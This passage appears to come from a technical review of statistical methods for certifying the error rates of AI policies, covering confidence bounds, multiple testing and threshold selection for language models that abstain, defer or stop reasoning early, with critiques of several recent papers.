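upper bound = average loss + s·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The middle term resembles an ordinary margin of error. The last term covers rare large losses that the sample may have missed, and it is the only term that contains the range B. It shrinks as 1/n, so a large range matters less as the sample grows. The logarithms contain a 2 because the method can fail in two ways, since either the average or s may be too low.

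For 1,000 losses of exactly 0.03, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0386, compared with 0.0434 for Bentkus. If 30 of the losses are 1 and the other 970 are 0, the bound is 0.053, which is worse than Bentkus. The last term contributes 0.0086 in both cases.

### A bound from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive a bound from an imaginary game. Take a candidate value r for the risk, and suppose a gambler who starts with one unit of money bets that the true risk is lower than r. Before each case, the gambler chooses a stake ν between 0 and 1, using only the earlier losses. When the loss L of the case becomes known, the gambler's money changes by the factor

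1 − ν·(L − r)

A loss below r increases the money and a loss above r reduces it. If the true risk equals r, this factor averages exactly 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who plays a fair game and can't go into debt has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times the starting amount. The evaluator can therefore rule out r if the money reaches that level. The upper confidence bound is the smallest r that the evaluator can rule out this way. All larger values are ruled out too, because the factor increases with r.

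Suppose r = 0.05, δ = 0.05, the stake is always 1 and the policy makes no errors. Each case multiplies the money by 1.05, so the money passes 1/δ = 20 after 62 cases. The exact binomial bound needs 59. But a single error would multiply the money by 0.05, so a gambler who expects errors should stake less.

The best stake depends on the variance v of the losses. For small stakes, the logarithm of the money grows on average by about ν(r − R) − ν²v/2 per case. After n cases it reaches ln(1/δ) if

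r − R = ln(1/δ)/(nν) + νv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when ν = √(2·ln(1/δ)/(nv)). Since v is unknown, the version that Bates and colleagues use estimates it from the earlier losses, as follows:

1. Set the first variance estimate to 1/4, the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have.
2. Before each case, compute ν from the formula with the current estimate, and use 1 if the result is larger than 1.
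3. After case i, update the mean estimate to (1/2 + the sum of the losses so far)/(i + 1).
4. Add the squared difference between the new loss and this mean to a running sum, and update the variance estimate to (1/4 + the running sum)/(i + 1).

The stakes are the same for every r, so a computer can find the bound by bisection. If the range B is not 1, the evaluator first divides the losses by B, as before.

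With the best stake, the margin is about √(2v·ln(1/δ)/n). This is the middle term of the empirical Bernstein bound with ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), and without the last term, which widens that bound. The advantage is largest when losses barely vary. For 1,000 losses of 0.03, the stakes soon reach 1 and the bound is 0.0331. No valid bound could be below 0.0329 here, because the same data could come from a policy whose loss is 1 on slightly under 0.3% of cases and 0.03 on the rest.

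The bound depends on the order of the cases, so the evaluator must fix the order before looking at the losses. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe a valid way to average the money over many random orders, but in their experience the averaging neither helps nor hurts. Ville's inequality holds throughout the game, so an evaluator who plays it at r = α can stop and issue the certificate as soon as the money reaches 1/δ. Stopping early like this would invalidate the exact binomial bound.

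### The comparison on beta-distributed losses

In the simulation by Bates and colleagues, a parameter a, set to 0.1, 1 or 10, controlled how tightly the beta-distributed losses clustered. The variance of such a loss is μ/(a + μ) times that of a binary loss with the same mean μ. This ratio is 1/2 for a = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, and about 1/10,000 for a = 10 and μ = 0.001. The betting bound was the tightest for all these distributions.

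The formulas show how large the differences are. For a typical sample of 1,000 losses with a = 10 and δ = 0.1, each bound adds roughly this much to the observed average:

| Mean loss | Simple Hoeffding | Hoeffding–Bentkus | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

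When the mean loss is 0.001, the empirical Bernstein bound is looser than Hoeffding–Bentkus even though it uses the variance, because its last term is 0.007 no matter how little the losses vary.

The betting bound can also help with importance weights. Suppose the weights can reach 5 but are close to 1 for nearly all cases, and the policy errs on 30 cases out of 1,000. Rejection sampling would still discard about 80% of the cases and give a bound of about 0.058 at δ = 0.05. The betting bound uses all 1,000 weighted losses and gives about 0.05. If instead most weights are either 0 or 5, the weighted losses vary almost as much as their range allows, and rejection sampling with the exact binomial bound is better.

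## Choosing a policy and certifying it on the same data

A developer often has several candidate policies and only one held-out set. The candidates may be different models, or one model with 20 different thresholds for deferring to a human. The usual guarantee no longer holds if the developer runs them all on the held-out cases, picks the one with the lowest upper confidence bound, and certifies it if that bound is at most α. The chosen policy may have done best on these cases only by chance.

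Suppose 20 policies all have error rates just above α, and the evaluator tests each at δ = 0.05. Each policy then passes with a probability of up to 5%. If the policies make their errors independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes can reach

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The figure is 23% with 5 policies and 92% with 50. On 1,000 cases, a policy with a true error rate of 5% makes 50 errors on average. The best of 20 such policies makes about 38, which is the largest number that passes the exact binomial bound at α = 0.05.

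Policies tested on the same cases seldom err independently. Two neighbouring thresholds lead to nearly the same decisions, so they tend to be falsely certified together. This makes the chance of at least one false certificate lower than the 64% under independence. Other kinds of dependence make it higher, up to 20 × 5% = 100% if no two policies are ever falsely certified on the same held-out set. The evaluator rarely knows how the errors depend on each other, so a safe method has to work under any dependence.

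### Certifying on fresh cases

The simplest remedy is to split the held-out set. The evaluator compares the candidates on the first part, freezes the winner, and computes its bound on the second part. Because the winner was chosen without using the second part, the ordinary guarantee applies regardless of how many candidates there were or how the evaluator compared them. If the winner fails certification, though, trying the runner-up on the same second part would bring the selection problem back.

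Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for certification. With 1,000 cases, the evaluator might use 200 to choose a policy and 800 to certify it. At α = δ = 0.05, the policy passes under the exact bound if it makes at most 29 errors on the 800 cases. A policy with a true error rate of 3% passes about 87% of the time, compared with 94% if all 1,000 cases were used for certification.

If the first part of the data, used to choose the policy, is small, the choice is also unreliable. Suppose one policy has an error rate of 3% and the other 19 have 5%, with independent errors. On 200 cases, the best policy makes 6 errors on average, but the lowest count among the other 19 is about 5. An evaluator who picks the policy with the fewest errors would choose the best one only about a third of the time.

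### When the error rate can only fall

No split is necessary if the candidates differ only in a threshold and raising the threshold can never increase the error rate. Take a policy that answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers. Its joint error rate is the share of all cases on which it answers wrongly. Raising the threshold can turn a wrong answer into a deferral but never the reverse, so the joint error rate can only fall. (The selective error rate, which counts only the answered cases, need not fall.)

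Bates and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound at every threshold, each valid only for its own threshold. They then choose the lowest threshold for which that bound and the bounds at all higher thresholds are below α, without correcting for the search.

The proof uses the bound only at t\*, the lowest threshold at which the true error rate is at most α. If the error rate changes continuously with the threshold, it equals α at t\*. Suppose the evaluator chooses a threshold whose true error rate is above α. That threshold must be lower than t\*, and the rule allows a threshold below t\* only if the bound at t\* is below α. But α is the true error rate at t\*, so the bound there has failed. This happens with probability at most δ because t\* depends only on the true error rates and not on the held-out data.

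On a finite list of thresholds, the true error rate may cross α between two entries. The same argument then works with the highest threshold whose error rate is above α.

The other bad thresholds do not add to the failure probability. Suppose the list runs from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the true error rate is above α at every threshold up to 0.55. A false certificate at 0.30 or 0.40 is possible only if the bound at 0.55 has also failed. That failure has probability at most δ, so the probability of any false certificate is also at most δ.

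With the exact binomial bound, the evaluator can take the lowest threshold whose own bound is below α, because the bounds at all higher thresholds are then below α too. Raising the threshold can remove wrong answers but cannot add any, so the error count never increases, and neither does the bound.

### Learn then Test

Many choices have no such order. The candidates may be different models, or the evaluator may be tuning a prompt and two thresholds at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed Learn then Test for this situation. It has three steps:

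1. List the settings to test, and for each one state the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the held-out data, using the exact binomial tail for binary losses or the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula for other losses between 0 and 1.
3. Apply a multiple-testing method that keeps the chance of even one false certificate, across the whole list, at or below δ.

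With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting then has a risk of at most α. The user may therefore pick any of them for any reason, including its performance on the same held-out data. A natural choice is the one whose policy defers least often on that data. The guarantee covers only the risk, though. The chosen policy's observed deferral rate is likely to be lower than its true rate, because the user selected the policy for its low observed rate.

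The oldest method for the third step is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings. Each bad setting then passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the probability that any bad setting passes is at most δ. This holds however their errors depend on one another.

For 20 settings and δ = 0.05, each p-value has to be at most 0.0025. If a setting makes no errors, the number of cases it needs at α = 0.05 is

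n ≥ ln(20/0.05) / (−ln(0.95)) = 116.8

so the requirement rises from 59 clean cases to 117. The table gives this requirement for other numbers of settings, the number of errors the exact bound allows on 1,000 cases, and the chance that one particular policy with a true error rate of 3% passes:

| Settings | Clean cases needed | Errors allowed in 1,000 | Chance a 3% policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
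| 1 | 59 | 38 | 94% |
| 5 | 90 | 34 | 80% |
| 20 | 117 | 31 | 62% |
| 100 | 149 | 28 | 40% |

In the running example, a policy with 30 errors in 1,000 cases has an exact p-value of 0.0013 and still passes if it is one of 20 candidates. Correcting for the 20 candidates raises its upper confidence bound from 0.0405 to 0.0485. The policy would not be certified with the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is e times larger, at 0.0035.

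Whether Bonferroni is better than splitting the data depends on the candidates. If all 20 are nearly the same policy with an error rate of 3%, the choice among them hardly matters, and splitting certifies the chosen one 87% of the time, compared with 62% for Bonferroni. If only one candidate is good and the other 19 err 5% of the time, Bonferroni still certifies the good one 62% of the time, but splitting does so only about 29% of the time because it usually picks the wrong candidate.

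N must count every setting the evaluator might have certified, not just those that look promising afterwards. If a developer looks at the results for 20 thresholds and then chooses a twenty-first to avoid the observed errors, dividing δ by 21 does not restore the guarantee, because the new threshold was fitted to the held-out data.

An evaluator can test one policy against several requirements without correcting for multiple testing. For example, a user may want an error rate of at most 5% and no more than 10% of runs to exceed a time limit. The evaluator computes a p-value for each requirement and uses the larger one. A policy that violates either requirement can pass only if the p-value for that requirement is at or below the significance level, and the probability of this is at most the significance level.

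Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a new bound that holds for all thresholds at once, including those between the tested ones. Although they carefully optimised its constants, the bound remained very conservative for controlling the share of false labels until the held-out set had around 100,000 cases. They suggest that it does worse because it solves a harder problem than necessary, since a user needs only a finite list of settings.

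### Testing in a fixed order

Bonferroni treats all settings alike, but an evaluator often knows beforehand which are safest. Fixed-sequence testing uses this knowledge. The evaluator orders the settings, usually from most to least cautious, and tests them in that order, each at the full δ, certifying those that pass and stopping at the first failure.

Testing the settings in order and stopping at the first failure needs no correction for the number of settings. A false certificate is possible only if the first setting whose true risk is above α passes, because every earlier setting has risk at most α and the evaluator can reach later ones only by certifying this one. It passes with probability at most δ. With an exactly calibrated p-value, the probability of a false certificate equals δ, whereas with Bonferroni it is typically much smaller.

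The evaluator has to set the order without using the certification data. If the evaluator sorts 20 bad policies by their observed errors, the luckiest comes first, and the chance that it passes is again up to 64%. The argument fails because the first bad setting now depends on the certification data. Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one can keep good policies from being certified. If the first policy on the list has an error rate of 10%, it will almost certainly fail, and the evaluator can't certify the other 19 even if they never make an error.

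The threshold rule of Bates and colleagues is a fixed-sequence test that starts at the highest threshold and works down, so on a finite list of thresholds it is valid even if the error rate sometimes rises with the threshold. Bates and colleagues write that without monotonicity they would need a result that holds uniformly over thresholds, but their rule doesn't need one because it also checks every higher threshold. Monotonicity still helps, because it means few good settings lie beyond the first failure. Hulsman's review of these methods, *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), describes Learn then Test as the extension of the threshold rule to any risk function.

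An evaluator who expects some settings to work but doesn't know which ones can start the search at several places. With four starting points, each sequence uses δ/4 and runs until its first failure. At δ = α = 0.05, a policy needs 86 clean cases, whether there are 20 settings or 1,000.

Fixed-sequence testing can be only slightly better than Bonferroni when data are plentiful. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 photographs to choose among 1,001 thresholds for a model that lists the objects in a photograph. When they allowed an average share of wrong labels of up to 50%, the median photograph received six labels under fixed-sequence testing and five under Bonferroni.

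If there is no obvious order in which to test the policies, the evaluator can learn one from separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for an object detector with 6,250 combinations of three thresholds. They used part of the held-out data to find a path through combinations that were about equally close to violating each of three requirements, then ran a fixed-sequence test along that path on the remaining data.

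Graphical testing includes Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing as special cases. The evaluator divides δ among the settings and decides in advance where each share will go if its setting passes. With two policies and δ = 0.05, each might start with 0.025. If the first passes, its share goes to the second, which is then tested at 0.05. The method is the Bonferroni correction if no shares are passed on, and a fixed-sequence test if the first setting starts with all of δ and each setting that passes gives it to the next. The shares never add up to more than δ, and Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Frank Bretz and colleagues that the method is valid. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on image classification with two thresholds, the chosen settings violated a requirement in 10% of random data splits. This equaled the δ they had allowed, so the method was hardly conservative.

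### CP-Agent

*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bonferroni split of δ for a language-model agent that solves programming-contest problems. The agent writes a program, checks it, and then submits or revises it, with up to five attempts. An error is a submitted program that fails the contest's hidden tests.

The candidates were five versions of the agent, all specified in advance. The first was the language model alone. The others added, one after another, a check against the public tests, small experiments to try out ideas, extra generated tests, and a memory of past repairs.

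Wang and colleagues ran each version on 166 calibration problems. For every attempt, they computed an exact upper bound on the chance of a wrong submission and an exact lower bound on the chance of a correct one. They set δ to 0.10 and split it equally among four kinds of bounds, which left 0.025 for this pair. They then divided the 0.025 equally across the two bounds, five versions and five attempts, which left 0.0005 for each individual bound. The method also divides δ among possible thresholds for submitting a program, but the experiments had only one threshold, so this step did not reduce each bound's share.

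With only 166 problems, this makes the bounds much looser. If a version made no wrong submissions on any of them, the upper bound for that attempt would be 4.5%, compared with 1.4% if the evaluator could use all of δ for it. But all the bounds hold together with probability at least 90%, so the evaluator can legitimately choose the version with the best certificate.

That certificate is a lower limit on the probability that the agent submits a correct program within five attempts without first submitting a wrong one. It rose from 3.6% for the bare model to 25.4% for the full agent, which Wang and colleagues selected. The 25.4% is the lower limit on the chance of no wrong submission in five attempts (79.5%) minus the upper limit on the chance of still being undecided after five attempts (54.1%).

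The paper reports a guaranteed lower limit of 63.9% on the bare model's chance of making no wrong submission, which is hard to explain. The bare model submits whatever it writes, and its first program was correct on only 25.8% of the test problems. Unless the calibration problems were far easier, its chance of making no wrong submission can't be much above 26%.

The guarantee also requires the calibration problems and the later problems to come from the same distribution, which the paper states as an assumption. The calibration problems date from the first quarter of 2025 and the test problems from the second. Wang and colleagues also ran the selected agent on a different benchmark, ICPC-Eval, where it solved 33.9% of the problems. They note that this is above the certified 25.4%, but the theorem does not cover other benchmarks, so the comparison does little to confirm the guarantee.

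### A threshold search without a correction

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, searched over thresholds without dividing δ. They studied workflows in which one language-model component plans, two propose solutions, one verifies them and one writes a summary. Their policy skips the verifier or the summarizer when a small model predicts that this is safe enough. An error is a skip that leads to a lower score than the full workflow's.

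For each kind of skip, Xu and colleagues tried thresholds on the predicted safety in steps of 0.05. In the reported configuration, a threshold was eligible if it led to no errors on the calibration cases, its average score was at least that of the full workflow, and a Wilson upper bound on its error rate was at most 15%. They chose the eligible threshold that saved the most tokens. They state that each bound applies to a single threshold and does not account for the search over thresholds, and that the bounds give no guarantee if the distribution changes.

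The Wilson bound is too optimistic here even for a single threshold. At the 80% confidence level used, five error-free skips bring it below 15%. But a policy with a 15% error rate makes five error-free skips 44% of the time, more than the 20% that this confidence level allows. The exact bound would need ten error-free skips to fall below 15%, or 29 with a Bonferroni correction for 21 thresholds.

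These weaknesses probably didn't change which thresholds passed. The smallest of the four calibration sets described in detail had 50 cases and no errors. With a correction for 21 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the exact upper bound on its error rate is 11.4%, below the 15% limit.

Xu and colleagues could also have avoided the correction by dividing the number of errors by all cases instead of only the skipped ones. Raising the threshold replaces some skips with the full workflow, which by definition makes no errors, so this joint error rate cannot rise. The threshold rule of Bates and colleagues would then have covered the whole threshold search for each kind of skip.

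The better evidence comes from test cases that were not used to choose the thresholds. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the policy made no errors in five settings of 100 to 250 cases each, and one error on 100 multiple-choice questions. The exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.2% for no errors in 250 cases and 4.7% for one error in 100. Each bound is an ordinary certificate that holds on its own with 95% confidence. For all six to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to use δ/6, which raises the multiple-choice bound to 6.7%.

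## Policies that abstain, defer or stop early

Suppose a policy that can defer to a human acts on 600 of 1,000 held-out cases and errs on 12 of those 600. Its observed joint error rate, the share of all cases on which it acts and errs, is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Its observed selective error rate, the share of errors among the cases on which it acts, is 12/600, or 2%. At δ = 0.05, the exact binomial upper bounds are about 1.9% for the joint rate and 3.2% for the selective rate. With a tolerance of 2.5%, the evaluator could therefore certify the joint rate but not the selective one.

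The joint rate suits an organisation that wants to limit automated mistakes per thousand cases received. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have received needs the selective rate.

The joint error rate equals the selective error rate times the share of cases on which the policy acts, so a poor policy can achieve a low joint error rate by rarely acting. A policy that never acts has a joint error rate of zero and meets any tolerance. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), when the language model Jais answered only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, 44.8% of its answers were wrong. Its joint error rate was still only 9%, which would meet a joint tolerance of 10%.

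A joint certificate therefore needs a measure of usefulness alongside it, usually coverage, which is the share of cases on which the policy acts. Coverage can have its own confidence bound. If the policy acts on 600 of 1,000 cases, the exact 95% lower bound on coverage is about 57%.

### The binomial bound with a random denominator

The joint rate uses a loss of 1 when the policy acts and errs, and its denominator is the fixed number n, so the exact bound applies as usual. The selective rate's denominator is m, the number of cases the policy acts on, which varies from one held-out set to the next.

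The exact bound still works if the threshold for acting is fixed in advance. Let a be the true coverage and r the true selective error rate. Each case then falls into one of three categories: the policy defers with probability 1 − a, acts correctly with probability a(1 − r), or acts and errs with probability ar. The chance of m actions and k errors is

P(m actions, k errors) = n!/(k!(m − k)!(n − m)!) · (ar)ᵏ · (a(1 − r))ᵐ⁻ᵏ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

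The chance of m actions is C(n, m) · aᵐ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels everything that involves a or n:

P(k errors, given m actions) = C(m, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

Given m, the errors are therefore like heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability r. The exact bound computed from k and m fails with probability at most δ for every value of m, and so also on average over m. Dong and Shinnou (2026) give this proof in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They state it for exchangeable cases, whose order carries no information, but the binomial step needs independent cases.

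If the policy acts on no held-out case, the evaluator has no evidence about r and sets the bound to 1, which is always valid. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) includes this rule in its definition of the bound, which it uses for language models that may reply "I don't know".

One could instead bound the joint rate from above, bound the coverage from below, and divide. If each bound has failure probability δ/2, the example gives 0.0209/0.569, or about 0.037. This is valid but looser than the direct bound of 0.032.

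Another approach turns the selective rate into an average over all n cases. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct action and α to an abstention. The mean of this loss is

(joint error rate) + α(1 − coverage)

which is at most α exactly when the joint error rate is at most α times the coverage, or in other words when the selective rate is at most α. The loss is no longer binary, so the exact bound doesn't apply. In the example with α = 0.05, the total loss is 12 + 400 × 0.05 = 32. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value for 32 in 1,000 is 0.010, while the exact p-value for 12 errors in 600 is 0.00013. For a certificate, the direct calculation is clearly better.

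The average is useful for methods that limit the expected loss instead of the chance of a bad policy. Angelopoulos shows that choosing the threshold by its observed loss raises the expected loss only slightly above α, provided that removing one case hardly changes the threshold. Dividing this excess by the coverage gives the excess in the selective rate, so an excess of 0.01 allows a selective rate of α + 0.05 if the policy acts on one case in five. The corollary in the paper omits this division, so it is too optimistic at low coverage. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same loss shifted down by α, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of large held-out sets.

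### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

Raising the threshold can't raise the joint error rate, but it can raise the selective one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the policy answers everything and both error rates are 9%. With a threshold of 0.90, it answers 40 questions and gets 6 wrong. The joint rate falls to 6%, but the selective rate rises to 15%, because the policy withholds answers that were mostly right.

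This happens when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. For eleven small language models on two benchmarks, Shen measured the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 22 values ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and five were below 0.5. In the medical study, by contrast, another model, Qwen, reduced its error rate from 43.9% to 9.8% by answering only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident.

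Even with a good confidence score, a strict threshold leaves few cases for computing the bound. If a policy acts on 5% of 1,000 held-out cases, its selective error rate is estimated from only 50 cases, and even with no errors the exact 95% upper bound is 5.8%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the cases acted on and focuses on moderate coverage for the same reason.

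Small counts are a particular problem for fixed-sequence testing, which usually starts with the strictest threshold. If the policy answers only one question there, correctly, the upper bound on its error rate at δ = 0.05 is 0.95, so the search ends immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this in an image-classification experiment by dropping thresholds at which the classifier acted on fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. They used the exact binomial tail, with a tolerance of 15% and δ = 0.1. A certificate at those settings requires at least 15 error-free cases.

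### Two ways of searching for a threshold

For each pairing of model and benchmark, Shen computed an exact bound on the selective error rate at every confidence value that occurred among the 200 calibration questions. To pay for the search, Shen divided δ = 0.05 by the number of these values, which averaged about 20, and then chose the lowest threshold that passed. (Strictly, the list should not depend on the data. All 101 possible scores from 0 to 100 would make a safe list, at the price of a smaller share of δ for each.)

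At a tolerance of 20%, three of the 22 pairings passed:

| Model and benchmark | Share answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The figures come from separate test questions. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-14B got 21.5% of all TruthfulQA questions wrong, so it would have failed without abstaining.

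The small sample is a large part of why no pairing passed at 10%. With 200 answers and δ/20, the exact bound allows at most 8 errors, or 4%. The best model was wrong on 8.2% of the ARC-Challenge test questions, or about 16 in 200. It would probably have failed even without any correction for the search, since the bound would then allow only 12 errors.

Dong and Shinnou compared the simple Hoeffding bound with the exact bound on seven language models. Their policy samples ten answers to each question, measures how much their meanings disagree (semantic entropy), and answers when the disagreement is low enough. For each model, they split the data in half 100 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other.

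On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the results included these:

| Model and tolerance | Hoeffding: splits with no valid threshold | Hoeffding: share answered | Exact: splits with no valid threshold | Exact: share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5% | 89 | 34.5% | 0 | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5% | 100 | – | 0 | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% | 0 | 55.1% | 0 | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 0 | 86.0% | 0 | 87.4% |

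The exact bound matters most at strict tolerances. At a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.05, the simple Hoeffding bound needs at least 600 answered questions, and more if any answer is wrong. At a tolerance of 20%, the two bounds give almost the same policy.

The threshold search in these experiments lacks the guarantee that Dong and Shinnou prove. Their theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds on a list fixed beforehand. The experiments use the full δ at every threshold, which the paper justifies as fixed-sequence testing. But fixed-sequence testing must stop at the first failure, and the published algorithm tries every observed score and keeps the loosest one that passes, so a loose threshold can pass by luck after many stricter ones have failed.

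Some results look like this kind of luck. With Vicuna-13B at a tolerance of 5%, the exact bound yielded a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate on the test halves of those splits was 5.5%. In most other settings the test error rates were well below the tolerance, so a proper correction would probably have reduced coverage somewhat without changing how the bounds compare.

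### Separate limits for two kinds of mistake

Some questions have no right answer because they rest on a false premise or ask for something nobody knows. A policy can fail by answering such a question, or by answering an ordinary question wrongly. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, certifies a separate limit for each mistake.

Wagner tested five language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, four on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions and the fifth on 120 of each. The models' confidence in their answers hardly distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones they got wrong. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state was much better at recognising unanswerable questions, although much of this advantage came from differences in wording between the two sets of questions. One of Wagner's policies answers only if the model's confidence and the classifier's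 output each pass their own threshold. Another, the learned joint policy, combines the two into a single score.

The first risk is the share of unanswerable questions that the policy answers, with a tolerance of 15%. The second is the share of questions that the policy answers among the answerable ones the model gets wrong, with a tolerance of 50%. Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and computed exact bounds on another, so the search needed no correction. Each bound used half of δ = 0.10. For the model Gemma 2 2B, the learned joint policy answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions and 6 of the 22 answerable questions that the model got wrong. The bounds were 7% and 47%, so the policy passed both tests.

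Neither rate is a joint or selective error rate, because each denominator counts all questions of a particular kind, whether or not the policy answers them. A policy can therefore meet both limits and still give many wrong answers. Gemma 2 2B answers 28% of the answerable questions correctly. On a small test set, the learned joint policy let through seven of the model's eight correct answers. At that rate, it would give about 25 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 answerable questions, a selective error rate of about 44%.

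The certificates are also based on very few cases. With 22 wrongly answered questions, the second bound would be 0.13 even if the policy made no errors. On Qwen2.5-3B, every policy failed because it answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, which put the first bound at 0.16.

That failure was avoidable, because each test can use the full δ when the user only needs to decide whether the policy meets both limits. Dividing δ is necessary if the user wants both numerical bounds to hold at once. In the study, the two-threshold policy passed only on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. With δ = 0.10 for each test, it would also have passed on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B, where the larger of its two p-values was 0.063 and 0.067, respectively.

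On Llama-3.1-8B, the two-threshold policy let through 75% of the correct answers in the test set, compared with 31% for a policy that used confidence alone. The learned joint policy let through 81%, although these percentages are based on only 16 correct answers. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits for each of four models. The two-threshold policy passed in 68 splits for Llama-3.1-8B but only 18 for Gemma 2 2B. Among the splits where it passed, the test rate for unanswerable questions never exceeded its tolerance, and the rate for wrong answers exceeded its tolerance at most 5.6% of the time.

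### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

For early stopping, Dong and colleagues use a joint error rate, which is the number of right answers lost by stopping divided by the total number of questions. A policy that never stops early therefore has an error rate of zero, as does a policy that never acts. The share of tokens saved measures how useful an early-stopping policy is.

This loss also limits the fall in accuracy. Stopping changes the number of correct answers in two ways. It loses some answers that full reasoning would have got right, and it gains some that further reasoning would have spoiled. So

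(accuracy of full reasoning) − (accuracy with stopping) = (share lost) − (share gained)

and the fall in accuracy can't exceed the share lost. Certifying a loss rate of at most 5% therefore certifies a fall of at most five percentage points. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one policy lost 1.0% of the questions, but accuracy rose from 63.0% to 63.7% because it gained more than it lost.

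Dong and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. A fixed budget cuts off every question after the same number of tokens. A learned rule asks for provisional answers at up to 14 points and stops when a small classifier predicts that stopping is safe. The classifier looks at the model's confidence in those answers, how stable they are, how long the reasoning has lasted, and how often words such as "wait" occur in it. For each kind, Dong and colleagues tested candidates with the exact binomial test, from the most cautious to the most aggressive, and kept the cheapest one that passed. They covered 15 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, each with 50 random splits into calibration and test halves. With α = δ = 0.05, the results on the test halves included:

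| Benchmark and model | Tokens saved, fixed budget | Tokens saved, learned rule | Questions lost, fixed budget | Questions lost, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 20.5% | 22.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

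The learned rule did best where some answers settle much later than others. For one in ten of the GPQA-Diamond questions that full reasoning gets right, the correct answer settled only after roughly 6,000 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed budget must be long enough for most of these questions, while the learned rule can stop sooner on easier ones. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed budget with both Qwen3 models.

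On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark across many subjects, the fixed budget saved more reasoning than the learned rule with all four models. Full reasoning got 18% to 41% of the benchmark's questions wrong. A fixed budget can stop early on those questions without adding errors, because full reasoning would get them wrong anyway. The learned rule often kept reasoning on them because the provisional answers looked uncertain.

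Which kind of policy is better also depends on the tolerance and on prices. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better kind changed at least once as the tolerance rose from 5% to 20%. The savings above assume that the system can reuse its stored computation after each provisional answer. If it must send the reasoning again and pay for it as ordinary input, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints saves nothing with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro, while the fixed budget still saves about a quarter of the cost on each.

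The choice of bound mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of policy. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact test with Hoeffding's inequality, the learned rule's average saving at a tolerance of 5% dropped from 22.7% to 0.9%. Their calibration sets had between 99 and 660 questions, mostly too few for Hoeffding's bound at that tolerance. Keeping the exact test but correcting for all thresholds at once, instead of testing them in order, gave an average saving of 13.8%. At a tolerance of 20%, the difference was smaller. The exact test in order gave 59.2%, and Hoeffding's inequality gave 53.4%.

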